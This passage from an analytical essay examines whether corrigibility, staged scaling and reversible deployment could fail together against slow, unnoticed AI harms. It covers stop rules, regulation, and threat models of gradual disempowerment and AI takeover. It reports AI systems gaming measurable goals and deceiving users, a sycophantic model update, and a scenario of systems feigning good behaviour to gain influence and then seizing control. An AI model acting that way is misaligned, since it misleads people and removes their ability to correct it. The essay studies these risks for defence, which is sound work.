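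A review after one year would correctly conclude that the insurer had seen no harm and could still withdraw, but six weeks later withdrawal would no longer be possible.

The insurer could avoid this by finding the harm at least four and a half months sooner, slowing the loss of capacity to less than 3.8% a month, or starting with at least 26% more capacity. If it dismissed 40% of its claims staff at launch, capacity would fall below half after only about three and a half months.

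Planning to retrain people later does not solve the problem if training is slow. Gan and Gan show that an organisation needs enough skill at the start of an interruption to last until new training takes effect. If training takes four months to take effect, the insurer needs a starting capacity of 0.5 / 0.95³, or about 58%, so it would have to withdraw the AI by about month 10.5. It would have longer if doing the work by hand stopped the decline immediately.

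Real capacity would not fall so smoothly, and nobody has established that 5% a month is typical. But the insurer can avoid guessing by measuring its fallback capacity as regularly as it measures harm.

### Rehearsing a withdrawal

The most direct test is to switch the AI off in one office for a week and count completed cases, errors and the backlog. If the office normally settles 1,000 claims a day but manages only 600 by hand, it will have a backlog of 2,000 after five working days. If the AI can settle 1,200 a day when it returns, the office will catch up in ten days. After a permanent withdrawal, the backlog would keep growing until the company hired or retrained enough people or gave up some of the work.

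The company should record how long it would take to restore an acceptable service without the AI, and compare that with the time from the last rehearsal. If recovery took two weeks last year and takes six now, the release has become harder to undo, even if it has done no harm. A planned week without the AI in one office will probably give too optimistic a result, because other offices can help and staff can postpone difficult cases. So some rehearsals should be unannounced and include every team in the process.

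Regular practice between rehearsals slows the loss of skill. Gan and Gan describe two US rules that require it. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Encouragement alone is less reliable. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often they did. A company should therefore record how much unaided work each person does.

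The fallback does not have to perform as well as the AI. It could be a second supplier, a simpler procedure or a smaller service that covers only urgent work. Staff can also send more doubtful cases for review during a withdrawal. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the least prepared organisation found 21.5% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 50.6% when the rate was raised to 20%. Resolving the extra false alarms would take staff time, so the company should include them in the rehearsal.

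### Writing a stop rule

A stop rule states which results will make a company pause or withdraw a release. The company should write it down before launch, as with any release limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies to build safety margins into their limits and to use qualitative evidence as well as numbers. They prefer setting limits that are "good, not perfect" to waiting for better data. This approach suits slow-onset harm because the fallback may be shrinking while the company waits.

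Any stop rule trades false alarms against delay. The cumulative chart described earlier, which tracks weekly flags from a classifier, raises an alarm when its running total passes 200. A lower threshold would shorten the time needed to detect a real rise of 40 flags per week, but it would also produce more false alarms.

| Alarm line | Average delay in detecting the rise | Average time between false alarms with one chart | With 20 independent charts |
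|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 weeks | 18 years | 11 months |
| 160 | 8 weeks | 6.5 years | 4 months |
| 120 | 6 weeks | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| 80 | 4 weeks | 9 months | 2 weeks |

The best line depends on what the company does after an alarm. A false alarm every six weeks is tolerable if each one leads to a few days of investigation, but not if each one takes a product away from a billion people. The company can therefore use a low line for a mild response and a higher one for withdrawal, as in this invented rule:

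| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The running total passes 120 | Stop adding users and investigate within two weeks |
| The running total passes 200, and checks show that the classifier has not changed | Restore the previous version unless a named person outside the launch team gives written reasons not to |
| Two clinicians or expert testers independently describe the same harm | Stop adding users for two weeks and build a test for that harm |
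| Manual capacity falls to 65% | Stop transferring work to the AI until capacity recovers |

The last response does not depend on evidence of harm. In the insurance example, capacity would drop to 65% after about eight months, leaving five months before it fell below half.

The third signal, two testers' impressions, can be worth acting on even when it is usually wrong, though it is the easiest to dismiss because it looks weak beside data from thousands of users. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 releases would cause serious slow-onset harm, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the harmful releases and 15% of the harmless ones. They would flag 60 harmful releases and 135 harmless ones, so a flagged release would have a 31% chance of being harmful. If delaying a harmful release does four times as much good as delaying a harmless one does harm, a delay is worthwhile whenever that chance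 exceeds 20%. The company would delay about one release in five, and more than two-thirds of the delays would prove unnecessary. It could replace these invented rates with real ones by recording testers' concerns and what later happened.

Qualitative signals also tend to arrive before quantitative ones, because somebody has to notice a harm, define it and build a way to measure it before a company can count it. Rowe and colleagues add that social media posts can reveal problems missing from complaint logs, partly because AI affects people who never use the product.

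A company still has to decide which signals count. In August 2025, the loudest complaints came from users who wanted GPT-4o back, so a rule based on the number of complaints would have favoured GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model. Those users' distress was real and a good reason to plan the removal better, but it was not evidence that the model was safe. A stop rule should therefore require a description of the harm, specify whose reports can trigger a pause, and keep the first response small enough that the company can accept being wrong.

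### What the law requires after release

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to monitor their most advanced models after release and to report serious incidents. They have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to a person's physical or mental health.

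Incident reports work when a company can connect a particular case to its model, which is often impossible with slow-onset harm. In the earlier example, a new version raised the share of users in crisis from 0.15% to 0.18%. Nobody could tell which crises the release had caused, and the chance that it caused any particular one would be only about 17%. The company might therefore find no case that it had to report, even though the release had put 360,000 more people in crisis.

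The Code's rules on risk assessment are more likely to cover this. They require signatories to consider large-scale risks beyond the four that the Code specifies (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation). Public mental health is among the examples. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model. But the company first judges whether a gradual harm is serious enough to count.

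California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) is narrower. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations would not meet that definition, and neither would one that gradually made millions of people dependent.

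California's separate law on companion chatbots comes somewhat closer. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those numbers could show a trend, but not whether the chatbots caused it.

None of these rules requires a company's customers to show that they could manage without the AI. By contrast, Shelby (2026) explains in *The AI Resilience Gap* that British financial firms must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible conditions. These requirements cover AI, so a bank that relies on one model needs a realistic way to continue without it.

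A limit on disruption can miss a system that keeps running while its answers get worse. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that becomes less accurate as a bank attracts a new kind of customer. Every application receives a prompt decision, so the bank records no disruption. He recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate the model can become before the bank treats the service as failed.

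## Judging whether the safeguards would fail together

Corrigibility, staged scaling and reversible deployment all depend on somebody noticing a harm in time, so they may fail together. How serious this is depends on how often all three would miss the same harm and how much that harm could grow unnoticed.

### The argument in steps

1. Corrigibility prevents a harm only if someone sees a reason to correct the system.
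2. Staged scaling prevents a harm only if one of the stages shows it.
3. Reversible deployment prevents a harm only if someone sees it while the company can still afford to go back.
4. Some harms stay out of sight at every stage, and remain so until going back costs too much.
5. None of the three strategies prevents a harm of this kind.
6. A harm can stay out of sight even if the AI system behaves in the same way in tests and in use.
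7. All three strategies can therefore fail together without any deception.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Ordinary tests miss many rare and late harms, and organisations can lose the ability to work without a system, but the argument needs both to happen with the same release, and the ability to be lost before the harm is noticed. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is not an example, because users complained within days and the company could still restore the earlier version.

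The first two steps are slightly too strong. Developers could train a corrigible system to point out when a user seems to be growing dependent on it, so that the system itself supplies the reason for correction. A slow series of stages also gives outside researchers time to find a harm that the company's own checks miss. A harm discovered late may still be worth correcting, even if that requires large sacrifices. The argument shows that the three strategies give no protection while nobody has noticed the harm, but it doesn't show that the damage can never be repaired.

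### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harms. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of harms (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose 5% of all harms are invisible to every safeguard. Each safeguard still misses 10% of all harms, so it misses 5 of every 95 visible harms, or 5.3%. Only about 0.015% of the visible harms get past all three safeguards, but all the invisible ones do. In total, just over 5% of harms get through, about 50 times as many as with independent safeguards.

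| Arrangement | Harms that get past every safeguard, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 10 |
| Three safeguards with the shared blind spot | 501 |
| The same three, each missing half as many visible harms | 500 |
| The same three and a fourth with the same blind spot | 500 |
| The same three and a fourth that independently misses half of all harms | 251 |

Although the last safeguard is poor, adding it helps far more than improving the other three, because it doesn't share their weakness.

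A company can't find the blind spot by comparing what its safeguards catch. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches, multiplying their sizes, and dividing by the number of fish caught both times. If there are 1,000 harms in the example, two safeguards catch 900 each and have about 853 in common, so the same formula gives 900 × 900 / 853, or about 950. The estimate leaves out the 50 harms that no safeguard can detect. The company would conclude that each safeguard misses only about 5% of harms and that fewer than 2 in 10,000 get past all three, when the true rate is 501 in 10,000.

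Listing the signal that triggers each safeguard helps show whether the safeguards would fail together. If the same weekly count from one classifier leads the company to correct the system, hold back the next stage or restore the old version, the company has three possible responses but only one detector. A survey that includes people who don't use the product would give it a second detector.

Some rules, such as a minimum level of manual capacity, apply even without any sign of harm. A company could also let a whole deployment expire unless someone makes a new case for keeping it. Such rules limit the damage from harms nobody has imagined. They also restrict many releases that would have done no harm, so they make most sense where a deployment would be hardest to withdraw.

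### Three accounts of how slow harm could become catastrophic

A harm can get past every safeguard and still be minor. Three accounts describe how slow harms might grow into a catastrophe for humanity, each through a different mechanism.

Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can try many messages and keep the one that wins the most votes, but it can't use the same method to help voters work out which candidate would bring about the society they want. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning will widen the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and how well we can pursue other goals, until the pursuit of easily measured goals shapes society more than human intentions do.

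One of his examples is a police force that tries to reduce reported crime. Suppose a town has 1,000 crimes a year and residents report 60% of them. If an AI system helps the police bring reports down from 600 to 420, the same improvement in the figure could mean that crime has fallen to 700, or that there are still 1,000 crimes and residents now report only 42% of them.

Christiano expects that people will notice such failures for a while and choose better measures. As society becomes more complex, this work too will become too hard for people, and they will hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable. Eventually the combined effect of millions of such systems will work against any large attempt to fix the problem. He thinks there may be no single moment when people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will be getting richer for a time.

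This account includes deception in the everyday sense, though it doesn't need scheming. Christiano's systems manipulate customers and conceal police failures because doing so improves the numbers. They could pass a test scored on those numbers by doing the same. The second part of his post is about systems that behave well to gain influence, which is a form of scheming and a separate problem.

**Institutions that no longer need people.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these systems depend on people. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and without trying because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed at about 60% for over a century.

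If AI takes over most of this work, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikers lose their leverage, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Competition drives the change, because companies that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that don't. People speed it up when they stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

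Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows eightfold while the share that goes to people falls from 60% to 10%. People are a third richer, but they direct a much smaller part of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, and it could look like prosperity. If their share then falls to 5%, they are a third poorer than at the start. Absolute disempowerment comes when people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

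No single release would cause any of this, and each might benefit its users, so checking releases individually would not reveal the problem. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions is not enough.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual picture of a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an "accumulative hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI interact and gradually weaken institutions, markets and trust, until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

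Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and each disruption lowers that limit by 4%. After 17 disruptions, a shock of size 50 would break it, although no single disruption looked serious.

The accumulative hypothesis fits the argument about shared blindness less closely than the other two accounts, because much of the damage it describes is visible, such as misinformation, discrimination and mass surveillance, and some of the damage comes from deliberate misuse. The only thing people may fail to see is how much resilience they have left.

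| Account | What drives the harm | What people would see in the meantime | Why they could not reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first part | AI pursues measurable substitutes for what people want | Good figures and rising wealth | Repairs become too complex for people, and AI systems work against them |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Economies, states and cultures stop depending on people | Economic growth, perhaps with higher incomes | People no longer have enough economic or political power |
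| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society's resilience | A series of separate problems | Failures spread from one weakened system to the next |

The accounts also require different measurements. Independent surveys of crime victims would expose the false success in Christiano's example. To detect gradual disempowerment, researchers would need to track how much income and decision-making people retain. To detect accumulated damage, they would need to test how well institutions cope with a shock.

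### Whether people would notice and adapt

Slow harm leaves time to respond, and societies have used such time before to correct harms that ordinary users could not see. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. Leaded petrol is a less comforting example. It went on sale in 1923 and doctors raised concerns from the beginning, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021.

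Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts the idea of a slow-rolling catastrophe for related reasons. He expects unusually strong support for stopping such a catastrophe, because it would be more harmful than anything before it. He also expects a highly automated economy to be easier to monitor than today's, and asks why people could not keep replacing bad AI systems with better ones.

Carl Shulman made a similar objection in the comments on Christiano's post. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media, and that if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost all control. He therefore considers a long period of partial failure unstable.

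Kulveit and colleagues answer the historical argument by saying that even the worst past societies relied on people. This gave people some influence, and a society that failed to meet their basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how bad a society can get. They also doubt that noticing the harm would be enough to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend that money on influencing laws and public opinion. Christiano adds that a country that slows down may fall behind economically and militarily.

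On the podcast AXRP (2021), he described more concretely why it would be hard to go back. Once people have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from trying. Almost everyone doing anything would oppose the change, though he uses "everyone" loosely.

In his 2019 replies, Christiano conceded part of Shulman's point about timing. He wrote that the period described in the first part of his post could be quite brief, and that AI systems might take control by force about a year later. This weakens the objection that people would have plenty of time, but it also makes his account a less natural example of slow-onset harm, because the outcome depends on very fast progress near the end.

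Shulman's objection is harder to answer than the appeal to history. Judging by tools such as Clio, methods for detecting slow harm may improve as AI becomes more able to cause it. But someone still has to ask the right question and act on the answer in time. OpenAI, for example, was late to test for emotional reliance.

### How strong the pull of measurable goals is

Ngo also thinks measurable goals exert much less pressure than Christiano claims. Voters rarely scrutinise laws, and governments and police forces are slow to change, even to improve their figures. Large technology companies have enough cash in reserve to forgo some profit. Much economic growth comes from innovation, which is hard to measure in advance. A company that pursues revenue growth at any cost may go bankrupt, while a more patient competitor survives.

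Christiano answers that he expects organisations that pursue measurable goals to control a growing share of resources because those goals will become easier to achieve, not because competition will become fiercer. Survival and long-term profit are measurable too, and a patient company can pursue them.

The disagreement then depends on how developers evaluate AI. Training requires a great deal of feedback, so the feedback has to be cheap. Evaluation after release can be slow and expensive, and Ngo imagines academic disciplines studying the most powerful systems for years. A system that never trained on the results of these evaluations would have little chance to learn to game them. Christiano expects developers to search for training methods that produce good results on the expensive evaluations too. A system could then learn to satisfy the evaluators over a year or two without doing what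 people really want.

OpenAI judged its GPT-4o update partly by the kind of ratings it had used in training, so the evaluation was not fully separate from the training. Users soon objected to the model's flattery. The case supports Christiano's claim that a measured goal can distort a product, and Ngo's claim that people outside the process may object quickly. It provides little evidence about distortions too complex for users to recognise, which are the ones Christiano fears most.

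Christiano has also acknowledged that the story is probably unrealistic in several ways, and that his post skipped over how a system's aims carry over from short tasks to long ones. That gap is substantial because if systems trained on short tasks learn to follow the spirit of their instructions, the first part of his account largely fails.

### From many small harms to a catastrophe

Most slow harms, like the rise in German fuel margins, are far from catastrophic. A thousand harms of that size would be a serious public problem but would not threaten civilisation.

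Kasirzadeh replies that harms interact. Misinformation can weaken trust in elections, for example, and distrust can make it harder to regulate surveillance. Such interactions are plausible, but her hypothesis also requires damage to outpace repairs. In the earlier example, 17 disruptions halved the largest shock that society could absorb. If repairs restored half of each loss, leaving a net fall of 2% per disruption, halving that limit would take 35 disruptions, and if repairs restored each loss in full, the limit would never fall.

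Disruptions can also make a society stronger, as when a bank failure leads to better rules. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for others to determine, so nobody can yet use the hypothesis to judge how close a society is to collapse.

The same question about repair applies to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could keep an income through capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income, but argue that income alone would not preserve their control over institutions that no longer depend on them. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes that AI can replace people in almost every kind of work, and that people who see this happening fail to secure their rights while they still have the power to do so.

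### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years, first with no new safeguards and then with practical, affordable ones. They gave fairly high estimates for some of the risks closest to the three accounts.

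| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 18% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human goals | About 17% | 9% |

In these figures, "catastrophe" includes not only the end of human control but also more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or damage to rights and democracy on a comparable scale. A loss of $100 billion is about $83 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, so a slow harm could reach that total while remaining a minor nuisance to each person. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

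The experts may also have been more worried than their colleagues, since some volunteered and each rated only risks within their own expertise. Other features of the study could make it understate slow harm. Five years is a short time for harm to accumulate, and Saeri and colleagues suspect participants found it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a gradual social change.

Overreliance on AI came 8th when the experts chose the risks that concerned them most, but 20th in expected severity. One expert wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another, commenting on the loss of human agency, cited gradual disempowerment as a reason for putting the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with practical safeguards. These comments show that some specialists take slow-onset harms seriously, but the study's questions did not cover whether stage checks would miss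 such harms or whether AI systems would be scheming.

The study does identify another way protections could fail together. The experts gave most responsibility for managing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition may weaken both groups at once. A developer that fears losing to a competitor has a reason to relax its own precautions and to press governments for weaker rules. A company's internal checks and the law could then fail for the same reason, even if they relied on completely different evidence.

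### What the modest and the strong conclusions need

Safeguards can share a blind spot without any scheming. This requires only one kind of harm that an honest system can cause, that no stage reveals, and that comes to light after withdrawal has become too expensive. Real cases show these problems separately. The German fuel margins show how late a harm can appear, and the firm that gave up its accounting software shows how skills can disappear in the meantime. Nothing prevents the two problems from occurring together, but how often they would is unknown. The 5% in the example is invented, and a company's real figure could be much lower or higher.

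The strong conclusion is that such harm is likely to end in catastrophe. For that, four more things have to be true:

- The harm keeps growing until it threatens civilisation or human control over the future.
- People outside the companies also miss it, or can't agree on a response.
- The damage outpaces repair and adaptation.
- Nobody can reverse it later, even at very great cost.

For catastrophe to be more likely than not, each condition would need a probability of about 84% on average, given that the earlier ones hold. If each were 50% likely, the chance of catastrophe would be about 6%. These numbers show how confident someone would have to be in each condition to call catastrophe likely, but they are not estimates of the real risk.

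The main accounts claim less than this. Christiano wrote in 2019 that his median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He described his later scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, as one where alignment is harder and the outcome worse than he expects. Kulveit and colleagues call human disempowerment the likely result, but only if societal systems become increasingly misaligned with what people want. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulation deserves serious attention as a path to catastrophe but doesn't estimate its probability.

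Better evidence for the strong conclusion would be a harm that most people recognised but repeatedly failed to reverse because they depended on AI or no longer had the power to act. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement but did not prevent it, which is weak evidence against that conclusion.
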